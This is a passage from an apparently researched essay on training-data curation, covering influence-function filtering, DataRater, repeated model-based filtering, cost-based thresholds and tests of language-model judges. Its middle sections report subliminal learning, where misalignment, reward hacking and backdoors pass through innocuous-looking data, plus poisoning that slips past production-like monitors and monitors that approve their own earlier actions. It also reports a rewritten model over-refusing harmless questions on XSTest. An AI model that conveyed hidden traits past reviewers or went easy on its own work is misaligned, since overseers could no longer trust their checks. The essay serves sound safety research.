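In other experiments, removing the samples that seemed responsible had very little effect. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied abstention, or declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer. For four open models, the study used influence functions to find the 2.5% of fine-tuning samples that should most encourage abstention and the 2.5% that should most discourage it.

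In one sample from the second group, the user asks whether two pieces of music are similar "or not something you know?", and the answer compares them confidently. The influence score seems sensible here. Deleting such samples, or double-counting those that encourage abstention, should have made the models abstain more often. Neither had a consistent effect. The changes were no more reliable than those from random samples, and some reduced abstention. Trying different weights didn't help.

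Luo and colleagues then kept the questions and replaced the answers. Abstention rose in all four models when the new answers admitted ignorance, and fell when they encouraged the model to respond anyway. Rewriting random samples had a smaller effect, so the influence scores were useful for choosing which samples to rewrite, even though deleting those samples achieved little.

Rewriting probably works better than deletion because it adds something new to the training data, in this case a few hundred clear examples of saying "I don't know". If thousands of other samples also give confident answers to doubtful questions, deleting a few of them will hardly change the model.

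The same approach made OLMo 2 7B better at refusing harmful requests. Its score on one test rose from 0.79 to 0.88 when Luo and colleagues rewrote the encouraging samples as refusals, while deleting the discouraging samples left it at 0.78. But rewriting also lowered the model's score from 0.52 to 0.25 on XSTest, which checks whether a model refuses harmless questions that only sound dangerous. An expert therefore has to review the rewritten answers, a step that deletion doesn't require.

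Deletion also failed in a broader test that Rosser and Lee report in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on about 25,000 samples and looked at the model's habits, such as using bold type, presenting both sides of an argument and telling users that their feelings are valid. They ranked the samples for each habit with several methods, including influence functions, probes and a language-model judge, and removed the top 10% or 25%. For most habits, removing them worked no better than removing random samples. Refusal was the main exception.

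Their best guess is that the model picked up most of these habits from the plentiful chatbot-style text in its earlier training, and that fine-tuning brought them out by putting the model in the role of an assistant. Training on coding problems alone produced many of the same habits, which supports this view.

This helps explain why removing samples had a clear effect on bad advice. OLMo 3 gave aligned answers more than 95% of the time before Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned it, so the misalignment came from the fine-tuning samples. When a model already has a habit, or almost every sample reinforces it, no small set of samples is responsible for the habit.

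Rosser and Lee also tested their methods on a mixture of 12,000 samples, half harmless chat and half risky financial advice, in which the advice was the known source of the problem. They removed half of the samples each time.

| Ranking method | Risky samples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | – | 18.7% |
| Random | 50% | 13.9% |
| Influence function (EK-FAC) | 71% | 12.2% |
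| Probe | 76% | 2.7% |
| Language-model judge | 97% | 0% |

Here the judge that read the text did far better than the influence function. This doesn't contradict Paulo and colleagues, whose comparison was mainly about ranking samples that were all bad. Reading the samples can be enough when the task is to separate bad ones from good ones.

### Learning how much each sample should count

All these methods look for a particular behaviour or error. In *DataRater*, Calian, Farquhar and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind had the more general goal of making training more efficient. They trained a small model to weight every sample, and let the results of training determine what it should favour.

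The weighting model, called the DataRater, has 50 million parameters. It learns alongside a set of ordinary language models with 400 million parameters each, in a repeated cycle:

1. The DataRater scores each sample in a small batch of training text.
2. A formula turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. Each weight is e to the power of the sample's score, divided by the total for the batch. Scores of 1, 0 and −1 give weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.
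3. A language model takes two training steps on batches weighted in this way.
4. Software measures that model's loss on separate, held-out text.
5. The software works backwards through both training steps to calculate how the loss would have changed if the DataRater had scored the samples differently, and adjusts the DataRater accordingly.

If a little more weight on a sample would have lowered the held-out loss, the DataRater learns to give similar samples higher scores. This effect is closely related to an influence function, and for a single ordinary training step it equals the influence formula without H⁻¹, multiplied by the step size. Unlike an influence function, the DataRater learns to predict this value from the text, so it can score new samples without computing more gradients.

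Calian and colleagues trained the DataRater by reweighting samples but used it to filter them. In the final runs, they removed the lowest-scoring share of each batch and weighted the remaining samples equally.

The DataRater gave low weights to text with the wrong character encoding, errors from scanned pages or irrelevant content. In a test with deliberately corrupted text, its weights fell as the share of random tokens rose. An editor would have made much the same choices, but nobody had to describe these faults to the DataRater in advance.

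The benefit of filtering depended on how clean the data already was. Calian and colleagues tested three collections by training models with up to 1 billion parameters. On the Pile, a large and lightly filtered collection, and on C4 without its cleaning rules, filtering greatly reduced the computation needed to match a model trained on all the data, by up to 46.6%. On the finished version of C4, the improvements were minor, presumably because C4's rules had already removed most of what the DataRater would have filtered out.

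Training the DataRater took about 58% of the computation needed to train one 1-billion-parameter model. Even at the largest saving, filtering doesn't recover that computation until the second such model, or the first much larger one. Reusing the DataRater seems realistic, because the best share of text to remove was the same for models from 50 million to 1 billion parameters. However, Calian and colleagues used standard training lengths, which may have been too short for raw text to overtake filtered text, as it did in Mohri and colleagues' experiments.

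As with other attribution methods, people still choose what to measure, here the loss on the held-out text. That text came from the same collection as the training text, so the DataRater learned to help models predict that collection, whatever its biases.

### Removals that no reviewer can explain

C4's word list was crude, but Dodge and colleagues could read it, find the rule that had deleted a page and argue that the rule was wrong. Critics of an influence score have no comparable rule to dispute, because the score comes from a calculation over millions or billions of parameters. The rejected sample may also look no different from those the developer kept.

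The formula's errors matter little if every candidate for removal is plainly bad. A reviewer would have gladly removed all 5,900 pieces of career advice, so ranking them wrongly harms nobody. The errors matter much more when the flagged samples look ordinary. Models can pick up traits from harmless-looking data, so a reviewer who finds a polite answer about train times on the list can't tell by rereading it whether the score reflects a real effect or is one of the formula's many errors.

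Retraining can show how a large group of samples affects a model, but hardly ever how a single sample does. Paulo and colleagues needed 12 runs per condition to reliably measure the effect of removing 1,180 samples. The effect of removing one sample would be too small to distinguish from random variation between runs. A developer may therefore know that a removal list works as a whole but be unable to justify removing any particular sample to the person who wrote it.

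Approval also doesn't carry over from one model to the next. Experts who accept a written rule can expect it to mean the same thing next year, but influence scores differ between models. Each new model would bring a new list, and the experts would have no stated principle to check it against.

Side effects would also be harder to anticipate. OpenAI's image filter removed more pictures of women than of men, but someone who knew it targeted sexual imagery could have guessed to check for this. If the reason for a removal is unknown, a checker has to compare the removed and kept samples on many features, such as dialect, subject and source, and may still miss the one that matters.

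Reviewers can still inspect f, the behaviour that the developer asked the software to find. It deserves the most attention, because whoever chooses f controls which samples are removed. A company could define f as criticism of its own products, and the deleted samples might look random. Publishing the definition and the test questions would make such a choice much easier to notice.

The safest use of an unexplained score is to decide which samples an expert reads first, as Zhu and Cangelosi suggest for wrong labels. A developer who removes samples automatically should at least show that removing the same number at random doesn't work as well. Rewriting a sample leaves a better record than deleting it, because a reviewer can compare the old answer with the new one even if nobody knows why the sample was so influential.

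Goodfire's approach gives a readable reason, such as "jailbreaks as stories", but the reason could be wrong. Rathi and Radford had to discard some features from their sparse autoencoder because the descriptions fitted them poorly. A reviewer who sees only the description might approve the removal of samples that have little to do with it, so someone still needs to read some of the samples in the group.

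## Models reviewing data written by models

In several of the cases so far, a language model wrote some of the data as well as reviewing it. Llama rewrote biology papers as lectures and exams for O'Brien and colleagues, and in Anthropic's comparison Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged documents that Sonnet, or a version of it, had written. Anthropic also uses existing Claude models to develop future ones, according to *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026). A model's text may then pass on a trait that no reviewer can see in it, and a model that reviews data for its successor may repeat the oversights of the model before it.

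### A preference for owls, passed on in numbers

Cloud, Le and colleagues described this hidden transmission in *Subliminal Learning*, a July 2025 preprint that *Nature* published in April 2026. They prompted OpenAI's language model GPT-4.1 to prefer owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They then filtered out any reference to owls and fine-tuned another copy of GPT-4.1 on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, this second model chose the owl more than 60% of the time, according to Live Science's *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'*. Models trained on data from a neutral GPT-4.1 chose it 12% of the time, so the fine-tuning alone doesn't explain the change.

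Researchers call the model that writes the data the "teacher" and the model that trains on it the "student". The student never sees the prompt about owls, and the filter on the teacher's replies can be very strict. For a replication in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Nief, Fu and colleagues asked the teacher to continue lists such as "378, 232, 489, 550" and discarded every reply containing anything except three-digit numbers and separators.

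Cloud and colleagues found the same effect with a misaligned teacher, which gave harmful answers after fine-tuning. They removed numbers with well-known bad associations, such as 666 and 911, according to MeteoWeb's *L'intelligenza artificiale e il contagio invisibile* (2026), but the student still picked up the teacher's tendencies. One student proposed eliminating humanity when asked what it would do as ruler of the world. Code and written-out reasoning can also carry traits this way.

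### Why the two models need a common start

Subliminal learning works mainly when the teacher and the student start out as the same model. Cloud and colleagues support this with a theorem about a simplified case. Suppose a small change d to a model's parameters gives it a trait, and the changed model becomes the teacher. The student is the original model, and it takes one small training step to bring its outputs closer to the teacher's. J is a table of how fast each output changes as each parameter changes. Then

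teacher's outputs − student's outputs ≈ Jd

student's step ≈ (a positive number) × JᵀJd

dᵀJᵀJd = (Jd)ᵀ(Jd) ≥ 0

The last line measures how far the student's step goes in the direction of d. It is a sum of squares, so it can't be negative. The step therefore moves the student towards the teacher, unless d makes no difference to the outputs in the training data. The calculation doesn't require those outputs to be about the trait.

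A toy model with two parameters, p and q, that both start at 0 shows how this can happen. The model's preference for owls is p, and the number it writes is p + q. The teacher's p has been raised to 0.2, so it writes 0.2. When the student learns to write 0.2, gradient descent raises both p and q to 0.1, so the student ends up with half of the teacher's preference for owls. A different model whose number depended on q and a third parameter, r, could learn to write 0.2 without changing p.

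The theorem doesn't fully describe real training, which takes many steps and uses samples of the teacher's text. These samples contain less information than the teacher's full outputs. The theorem also doesn't cover the owl experiment, where the teacher had a different prompt but unchanged parameters. And it doesn't predict whether the effect will be large enough to notice.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation that covers prompted teachers. The experiments used two open models, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B and Google's Gemma 3 4B. A prompt such as "You love cats" shifted the teacher's internal activity in a particular direction, much like the persona vectors that Anthropic used to screen training data. Training the student on the teacher's numbers then shifted the student's activity in nearly the same direction.

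The best evidence that this direction carries the trait comes from experiments that changed it. When Blank and colleagues removed the direction from the teacher's activity but kept the prompt, the students acquired almost none of the trait. When they dropped the prompt and added the direction, the students did acquire the trait. Undoing the shift in a trained student removed more than half of the trait but not all of it, so other causes may contribute.

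This account also helps predict which traits will spread. Blank and colleagues tried 16 animals on each of three models. In Qwen, adding the direction for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs never made the model prefer that animal, and training on the teacher's numbers didn't transfer those preferences either.

The same direction means different things in different models. Adding a trait's direction to a model usually made it better at predicting text it had written with that trait. But adding OLMo's directions to OLMo made it worse at predicting Qwen's numbers. An unrelated model can therefore make little use of the pattern in Qwen's numbers, whether as a student or a reviewer.

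### How easily the effect disappears

Nief and colleagues found that the effect depends heavily on how the student is trained. They used LoRA, a fine-tuning method that freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of extra ones. The rank setting controls how many extra parameters there are. Cat preferences spread best at rank 8, which Cloud and colleagues had used for open models, while eagle preferences were weak at rank 8 and strong at rank 64. Dolphin preferences didn't spread at any rank. The effect faded at very high ranks, and it disappeared when the researchers trained all of the model's parameters. Blank and colleagues also found subliminal learning only with LoRA.

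The wording of the system prompt, a chatbot's standing instructions, also mattered. Nief and colleagues trained a student model, Qwen, at rank 8 on numbers generated by a teacher model that favoured wolves. During training, the system prompt identified the student as ChatGPT. They then asked the student about its favourite animal under three different prompts.

| System prompt during the test | Answers containing "wolf" |
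|---|---|
| "You are ChatGPT…", as in training | 97.9% |
| None | 13.0% |
| "You are Qwen…" | 0.9% |

(The untrained model's rate was 8.9%. Answers such as "wolverine" counted as misses.)

This makes accidental transmission less likely but makes the trait harder to find. A developer who tested this student without a system prompt would see a slight bias toward wolves, while a user whose prompt happened to match the training data would see a very strong one.

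Nief and colleagues found no subliminal learning in Llama 3.1. The strongest and most consistent results come from OpenAI's models, but OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders can't tell whether those results also depend on LoRA. These experiments give little reason to expect subliminal learning in pretraining, which adjusts every parameter. The risk is greater in fine-tuning because commercial fine-tuning services commonly use LoRA.

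Newer work shows the effect with a wider range of data and traits. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports it in eight new kinds of task. In one, summarising text, a preference for whales spread almost perfectly but a preference for giraffes didn't spread at all. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that students can also acquire better letter counting, a tendency to hack when acting as agents, and a backdoor (a behaviour that appears only after a certain trigger). Like Nief and colleagues, it found that the effect is sensitive to the exact set-up.

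A teacher model can pass on a trait other than its own. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) measured how each of 30 colour traits in a teacher affected all 30 in its students, and found transfer between traits in the same cluster. A developer who tests a student only for the teacher's known trait may therefore miss a related one.

### Would a human reader have done better?

A human expert would almost certainly not have detected the preference for owls in the number sequences. The filter had already removed everything a person could object to, and a list such as "412, 533, 654" has no connection to owls that a person could recognize. Oskar Hollinsworth, who reviewed the study for *Nature*, told Live Science that it was as if students took a class in underwater basket weaving and picked up the professor's addictions to drinking and gambling.

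A person can still ask where the data came from. Cloud and colleagues suggest that safety evaluations may need to examine the origins of models and data as well as behaviour. A record of which model wrote each sample, and with what prompt, would have exposed the owl data immediately, but it wouldn't help if nobody knew the teacher was misaligned.

Automated reviewers that read for meaning can miss harmful training data, just as people can. In October 2026 Anthropic reported that training data could pass a monitor similar to those it uses in production and still make a small research model misaligned, according to Infobae's *Anthropic logró que Claude escribiera textos "inocentes" sobre apicultura y lucha libre* (2026).

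Other methods don't rely on meaning. Schrodi and colleagues, whose work Nief and colleagues summarise, looked for the tokens where a teacher with the trait and one without it would have written different things. Leaving those tokens out of training eliminated the effect, but this method requires access to the teacher and a good idea of what to compare it with. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* reports that its method, STIFLE, identified and prevented the transfer without harming the student's performance on its task. The traits in its eight tasks were animal preferences that the researchers had planted, so the method still needs a test on data with faults that nobody planted. Influence functions are another candidate, but they would give the reviewer a score without an explanation.

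The simplest precaution is to choose a student from a different model family. That should help against accidents but may not stop an attacker. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of research papers, lists a finding that subliminal data poisoning can work across different base models, even after idealised filtering and full paraphrasing of the text.

A preference can also come from the choice of data, with no teacher model involved. Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, had a computer generate lists of random numbers from 0 to 999. They estimated how training on each number would affect a model's favourite animal, then trained the model on the same lists but masked some of the numbers so that it didn't learn to predict them. By choosing which numbers to mask, they could change the animal the model named. The most effective numbers differed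 between models and even between training runs of the same model. They call the work preliminary and don't know why the method works.

The experiment used deliberately chosen numbers, so it doesn't show that a model's ordinary filtering decisions would have such an effect. But it does mean that a reviewer that only removes text could still pass something on.

### One model filters for the next

Young (2025), in *If It's Nice, Do It Twice*, proposes that models do exactly this kind of reviewing for their successors. The process starts with a corpus, a written constitution that defines unacceptable content, and an acceptance threshold:

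1. Train a model on the corpus.
2. Have the model score every document against the constitution.
3. Remove the documents that score at or above the threshold.
4. Train a new model on what remains, and repeat.

Young expects the first model to catch obvious material, such as slurs and direct instructions for violence. Later models, trained on cleaner text, might recognise subtler cases. Meta reportedly used Llama 2 to filter training data for Llama 3, but Young knows of no systematic study of repeated filtering. *If It's Nice, Do It Twice* contains theory but no experiments.

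The theory first shows that the process must end, because each pass can only remove documents and the corpus is finite. At that point, the final model rejects nothing in its own training data. These results guarantee very little, because they would also hold for a filter that deleted the whole corpus or a model that accepted every document. Young acknowledges that a vague or mistaken constitution would produce a corpus with the same flaws.

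Young claims that harmful content falls exponentially with repeated filtering. If each pass removes a share p of the remaining harmful documents, the share left after n passes is (1 − p)ⁿ. Young calls a constant p a weak assumption, since the models don't have to get better at filtering.

Suppose harmful documents make up 1% of the corpus and each pass removes 80% of those it can detect. The middle column of the table shows Young's assumption. In the last column, a tenth of the harmful documents are of a kind that none of the models can detect. All figures in the table are shares of the original corpus.

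| Passes | Every harmful document is recognisable | A tenth are invisible to every pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.28% |
| 2 | 0.04% | 0.136% |
| 3 | 0.008% | 0.107% |
| 10 | 0.0000001% | 0.100% |

With the blind spot, three passes leave about 13 times as much harmful text as they would without it, and the next seven passes remove almost nothing more. In a corpus the size of O'Brien and colleagues', three passes would leave about 439,000 harmful documents instead of 33,000. Shilov and colleagues' experiment with Spanish stories suggests that even a small share of leftover text can matter.

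The assumption of constant quality is therefore stronger than it looks, because Young's formula requires the new model to find 80% of the documents that its predecessor missed. A second pass helps only if the new model scores some documents differently from the old one. C4's word list, for example, has constant quality, but running it again would remove nothing, because the first pass already removed every page with a listed word.

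Young concedes that the first pass may remove the easy cases, so later passes may catch less. But if the first pass catches 80% and the second catches half of the rest, together they catch 90%. This is a fair argument for a second pass but not for a fifth, and it leaves out the cost. *Building Safer AI from the Ground Up*, a similar proposal with a single round of filtering, estimates that running a language model over all the training data would cost about 4.3% as much as training a model like GPT-3. Young's scheme also requires training a new model for every pass. A developer could afford this if it was going to train the next generation anyway, or if small models can do the filtering.

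### What repeated filtering does to good text

Every pass can also remove harmless documents. If each of three passes wrongly removed 5% of the harmless documents that remained, about 14% would be gone at the end. Passes after the first catch more harmful text and lose more harmless text only if the models make different mistakes.

Young offers a formula to limit the damage. If S is the share of harmful documents that the filter removes, U is the number of useful documents, and B is the number that are both useful and harmful, the share of useful documents kept should be at least

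1 − S × B/U

The formula can't be right as stated, because it ignores false alarms. If a corpus has 1,000 useful documents, 50 of which are also harmful, and a filter deletes everything, then S is 1 and the formula implies that at least 95% of the useful documents survive, when none do. Even a filter without false alarms could break the limit by removing those 50 documents before the other harmful ones.

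Young also suggests reweighting as a gentler alternative. The model compares documents in pairs, and each document's chance of appearing in training is multiplied by the share of comparisons it wins. The effect is mild for a round or two, but it compounds. If one document keeps winning 60% of its comparisons and another 30%, each round halves the second document's chance of appearing relative to the first's. After ten rounds, that relative chance has fallen by a factor of about a thousand, which is close to removal.

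It is also unclear whether a model trained only on clean data makes a good reviewer. Young thinks such a model would notice overtly harmful text because it looks unlike anything in its training data, but *Building Safer AI from the Ground Up* argues that a model that has never seen deceptive language may be worse at detecting deception. Rathi and Radford's filtered model gives each view some support, since it readily refused medical questions but had trouble telling branches of medicine apart. A similar reviewer might recognize that a document is about viruses but be unable to judge whether it is dangerous.

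### Relatives as reviewers

The size of the blind spot depends on how alike the successive models are. The comparisons of several judges showed that errors are more correlated among models from the same developer. The models in Young's scheme would be more alike than most, because each would train on part of its predecessor's corpus and apply the same constitution.

Models may also be lenient towards their own work. *AI Safety at the Frontier* lists a finding that monitoring models were up to five times more likely to approve an action when it appeared as their own previous turn in the conversation. Implicit cues caused this, not explicit statements about who had taken the action, so removing the author's name from a document might not make a model review it more strictly. The finding is only indirect evidence about curation because it concerns actions, not training documents. It would be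 most relevant to a scheme such as the one in *Building Safer AI from the Ground Up*, in which a model rewrites doubtful documents instead of deleting them. Rewriting also creates the model-written text that subliminal learning requires.

Using reviewers from another model family is the obvious remedy for shared errors. If an unrelated model could remove half of the invisible documents in the example above, the harmful share would eventually fall towards 0.05% of the corpus, whereas more passes by the original line of models could never bring it below 0.1%. The gain would be smaller if the two families had learned the same mistakes from the same web pages.

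An unrelated model may be the wrong reviewer for subliminal signals. Blank and colleagues' results suggest that the pattern in Qwen's numbers is much easier to detect with Qwen. A developer could take a relative of the teacher and check whether adding a suspected trait's direction makes it better at predicting the data. This check works only for traits the developer already suspects. An unrelated model could still judge the documents' content.

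### Can people audit the final corpus?

Young argues that people could check the final corpus because documents, unlike a model's internal activity, are readable. Librarians, publishers and content moderators already review text. Reviewers could draw a random sample of the corpus and use standard statistics to estimate how much unacceptable material is left.

This is an advantage over trying to inspect the model, but it only helps with faults that a reader can recognise. The numbers written by the owl-loving model would pass review, and so would documents that are harmless separately but dangerous together, such as Young's example of a chemistry textbook, a hardware catalogue and a logistics tutorial. Young adds that repeated filtering may make this problem worse, because it removes the openly harmful documents and leaves those that look innocent individually.

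An expert may learn more from documents chosen using successive models' scores than from a random sample. Suppose one model gives a document 0.4 and keeps it, and the next gives it 0.6 and removes it. An expert could read such documents first, as Google's experts did with disputed ads, and find out whether the second model had detected something the first had missed or had started to interpret the constitution differently. The expert could also read the removed documents, unlike the pages that C4's word list deleted.

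## How an acceptance threshold is set and checked

Most of the filters in the earlier sections give each sample a score and remove it if the score crosses an acceptance threshold. Developers have chosen very different thresholds, usually with little explanation. If the scores are real probabilities, a simple rule gives the right threshold once the developer has decided how bad each kind of mistake is.

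### Putting a price on mistakes

A filter can wrongly remove a harmless sample, at a cost of Cᵣ, or wrongly keep a harmful one, at a cost of Cₖ. Suppose that correct decisions cost nothing and that a sample has probability p of being harmful. Removing it is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so removal has an expected cost of (1 − p)Cᵣ. Keeping it has an expected cost of pCₖ. Removal is the cheaper choice when

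pCₖ > (1 − p)Cᵣ

which is the same as

p > Cᵣ / (Cᵣ + Cₖ)

*Misaligned by Design* (2025) traces this rule to a 2001 paper by the computer scientist Charles Elkan. If keeping a harmful sample is as bad as losing a harmless one, the cut-off is 0.5. If it is nine times as bad, the cut-off is 0.1. Two developers with different priorities can use the same classifier with different cut-offs, without retraining it.

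The rule also works in reverse, so a cut-off of t implies that a miss is (1 − t)/t times as bad as a wrong removal. If their scores were true probabilities, O'Brien and colleagues' cut-off of 0.0105 would imply that a miss is about 94 times as bad as a wrong removal, and Chen and colleagues' 0.939 would imply that it is about a fifteenth as bad. A company trying to keep weapons information out of its models is unlikely to hold that second view, so the scores probably weren't true probabilities.

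*Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) points out that when the costs differ between samples, each sample gets its own cut-off. For example, a developer might want stronger evidence before removing one of the few good pages in a rare language than before removing an English product review.

Adding up the damage from separate mistakes is only roughly right for training data, because the damage from one mistake can depend on how many others are made. Losing one of a thousand explanations of photosynthesis does almost no damage, but losing all of them does a lot. With harmful text, the first copy of a dangerous method may do most of the damage, and the tenth may add little.

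### Scores that are not probabilities

A classifier is calibrated if its scores match actual frequencies, so that, for example, 20% of the samples scored 0.2 are harmful. The cost rule needs calibrated scores, but many classifiers' scores are only good for ranking, as *To do or not to do* (2021) notes.

If a developer squares all the scores from a calibrated classifier, the samples stay in the same order, and a cut-off of 0.25 now removes exactly the samples that 0.5 removed before. Anyone who read 0.25 as a probability would conclude that the developer considered a miss three times as bad as a wrong removal, when the developer considered them equally bad.

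Language-model judges tend to be overconfident. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, had models predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. GPT-4-turbo agreed with the human majority 72% of the time, and its confidence was off by an average of 22 percentage points. Mistral-7B, a much smaller model, agreed 62% of the time, and its confidence was off by an average of 37 points. In another experiment, they aimed for at least 85% agreement by accepting GPT-4's answer whenever its confidence was 0.85 or higher. The accepted answers reached that target in only 0.1% of 1,000 random splits of the data.

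Calibration can also fail because harmful samples are more common in the classifier's training set than in the corpus. If the two sets differ only in this respect, a developer can correct for it with

odds in the corpus = odds from the score × (harmful-to-harmless ratio in the corpus ÷ the same ratio in the training set)

A score of 0.939 means odds of 15.4 to 1 that a document is harmful. Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of the classifier's training set was harmful but only 0.5% of the corpus is. The odds then fall to 15.4 × 0.005/0.995, or about 0.077, which is a probability of 7%. Removing documents at that probability implies that a miss is 13 times as bad as a wrong removal, instead of a fifteenth as bad. So Chen and colleagues' cut-off could have been quite cautious.

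The numbers 0.0105 and 0.939 therefore don't show which filter is stricter. To find out, someone would have to run both on the same labelled documents and compare their recall and false-positive rates.

A developer can also correct the scores by using labelled samples to convert them into probabilities. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) mentions two standard methods. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve, and isotonic regression fits a curve of any shape that never falls. Very low cut-offs remain hard to check this way because there are few harmful samples to count. If 1,000 documents with scores near 0.01 included ten harmful ones, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.8%.

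### What a second stage saves and loses

O'Brien and colleagues reduced false alarms by having a classifier check the documents that their keyword list had flagged. In an invented example of such a two-stage filter, only 5,000 of a million documents are harmful. The first stage catches 98% of these and wrongly flags 8% of the others. Of the flagged documents, the second stage confirms 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly confirms 5% of the harmless ones.

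| | Harmful removed | Harmless removed | Total removed | Harmful kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 4,900 | 79,600 | 84,500 | 100 |
| Both stages | 4,410 | 3,980 | 8,390 | 590 |

With the first stage alone, 94% of the removals are mistakes, even though its false-positive rate seems low. The second stage cuts removals by 90% but also returns 490 harmful documents to the training data, which raises misses from 100 to 590.

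The second stage saves 75,620 harmless documents from removal, about 154 for every extra harmful document it lets through. It is worth using for a developer who considers a miss less than 154 times as bad as a wrong removal. That includes a developer who really thinks a miss is 94 times as bad, but not one who thinks it is 1,000 times as bad.

If only 500 documents per million were harmful instead of 5,000, the same two stages would remove 4,439 documents, and 90% of those would be harmless. Developers rarely know the true share of harmful documents before they filter, so they usually can't calculate precision from recall and false-positive rates alone.

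### Choosing a cut-off in practice

Developers seldom put numbers on the two costs, and they have several other ways to choose a cut-off.

A threshold can be set by a removal budget, which fixes how much data to remove or keep. DCLM's developers kept the top 10% of pages, and O'Brien and colleagues chose their cut-off because it removed about 5% of the annealing data. A budget requires a good ranking but not calibrated scores, and the developer knows how much text will be left. The cost rule doesn't let the developer control that amount. *Adaptive Learning for the Resource-Constrained Classification Problem* (2022) points out that the rule's cut-off depends only on the costs, not on the data.

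A budget's weakness is that it doesn't depend on the amount of harmful text. In the example above, a 5% budget would remove 50,000 documents, at least 45,000 of them harmless. If 80,000 of every million documents were harmful, the same budget would leave at least 30,000 of those in place.

Another common choice is the cut-off with the best F1. This looks neutral, but it has a cost ratio built in. F1 can be written as

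F1 = 2 × (harmful documents flagged) / (all documents flagged + all harmful documents)

Flagging one more document that has probability p of being harmful adds 2p, on average, to the numerator of F1 and 1 to the denominator. This raises F1 only if 2p is greater than the current F1, so with calibrated scores and a large test set, the cut-off that maximizes F1 is half of that maximum. Glarou and Jaggi's medical classifier had an F1 of 0.78, which would put the cut-off at 0.39 and mean counting a miss as only about 1.6 times as bad as a wrong removal. A classifier's best F1 would have to be about 0.02 to imply O'Brien and colleagues' ratio of 94.

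With this method, how much a miss counts depends on the classifier's accuracy, when it should depend on how dangerous the text is. I can't see a good reason to use it for hazardous content, except to compare versions of a classifier.

A developer who has a cost ratio in mind but doesn't trust the scores can try many cut-offs on labelled documents and choose the one with the lowest total cost. *THORS* (2018) uses this method, which works with any score that ranks documents sensibly. The labelled set needs the same share of harmful documents as the corpus, or the developer has to correct for the difference. For example, if half the labelled documents are harmful but only 0.5% of the corpus is, the developer has to count each mistake on a harmless document 199 times.

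The most direct method is to train a model at each candidate cut-off, as Penedo and colleagues did for FineWeb-Edu and Chen and colleagues did for weapons content. This measures what the developer cares about, and it can reveal a filter that does well on labelled documents but badly in training. But it takes a lot of compute, so developers usually try only a few cut-offs on fairly small models, and Mohri and colleagues' results suggest that the best cut-off can change with more training. Someone also still has to weigh the trade-offs, such as whether lowering the score on weapons questions by one point justifies lowering the score on chemistry by half a point.

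For a hazard filter, I would use labelled documents to narrow the choice to two or three cut-offs and then train models on those.

### Testing whether a model can replace an annotator

All of these methods assume that the labels, which increasingly come from language models, are good enough. Krause and Chang stopped fine-tuning when a model agreed with experts as closely as experts agreed with each other, or when the model stopped improving. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) turns a similar idea into a statistical test that needs at least three human annotators and 50 to 100 samples.

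The test leaves out one annotator at a time and records, for each sample, whether the model or that annotator agrees better with the remaining annotators. Suppose two experts call a document harmful, a third calls it harmless, and the model calls it harmful. When the test leaves out the third expert, the model wins because it agrees with both remaining experts and the third expert agrees with neither. When the test leaves out either of the other two, the sample is a tie because the model and that expert gave the same answer.

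The model beats an annotator if its score is significantly higher than the annotator's score minus a margin. The margin accounts for the model's lower cost, and Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.2 for experts and 0.1 for crowd workers. A model passes if it beats at least half of the annotators.

One study tried six models on ten datasets. With simple instructions, every model failed on two of the datasets, one comparing chatbot conversations and the other rating summaries. Adding four worked examples to the prompt let some models pass on the summaries. Results also varied within a dataset. For pictures of skin lesions, the models did well on colour but had trouble with asymmetry and irregular borders. A developer should therefore test a judge separately on each category that it will label.

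The basic test can pass a model that never detects a rare category. Suppose three experts label 100 documents and all agree that five are harmful. A model that always answers "benign" ties with every expert on 95 documents and loses on five. That puts it only 0.05 behind, well within the margin of 0.2, so it passes. Tests of harm filters should use the modification that Calderon and colleagues propose for unbalanced labels.

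*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) is a newer version that would fail this model. It forms panels of human labels, replaces one label per document with the model's, and measures how much the panel's agreement drops. It counts only agreement beyond chance, so always answering "benign" gets no credit. By default, the model may increase disagreement by up to 10%, but the experts in this example never disagree, so the model may not add any. The new test also doesn't require the same people to label every document, a condition that 11 of the researchers' 20 datasets didn't meet.

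Omar and colleagues tested 18 models, which passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset combinations (35%). With the best prompt for each model, this rose to 95 (47%). Whether a model passed depended mainly on the task, so a judge that has passed with one kind of text may fail with another.

Passing doesn't prove that a model can replace a whole panel. Omar and colleagues replace one annotator, while a developer who uses a model to filter a corpus replaces all of them. Annotators make partly different mistakes, which a majority vote can correct, but a single model may repeat the same mistake on millions of documents. Neither test can detect a mistake that the model shares with the annotators. A model can also pass the newer test while disagreeing with a minority of the annotators, which is a concern for text in dialects that most annotators don't speak. For such cases, Omar and colleagues suggest running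 the test separately for each group.

### Judges that pass on uncertain cases

A judge may be good enough on clear cases and unreliable on the rest. Jung and colleagues let a judge answer only when its confidence is above a cut-off, and they set that cut-off with about 500 cases that people have labelled:

1. Start with a very high cut-off, such as 0.999.
2. Among the labelled cases above it, count how often the judge disagrees with people.
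3. Calculate an upper limit for the true rate of disagreement. The limit is higher than the observed rate because the sample is small.
4. Lower the cut-off step by step, and stop before the limit exceeds the rate that the developer is willing to accept.

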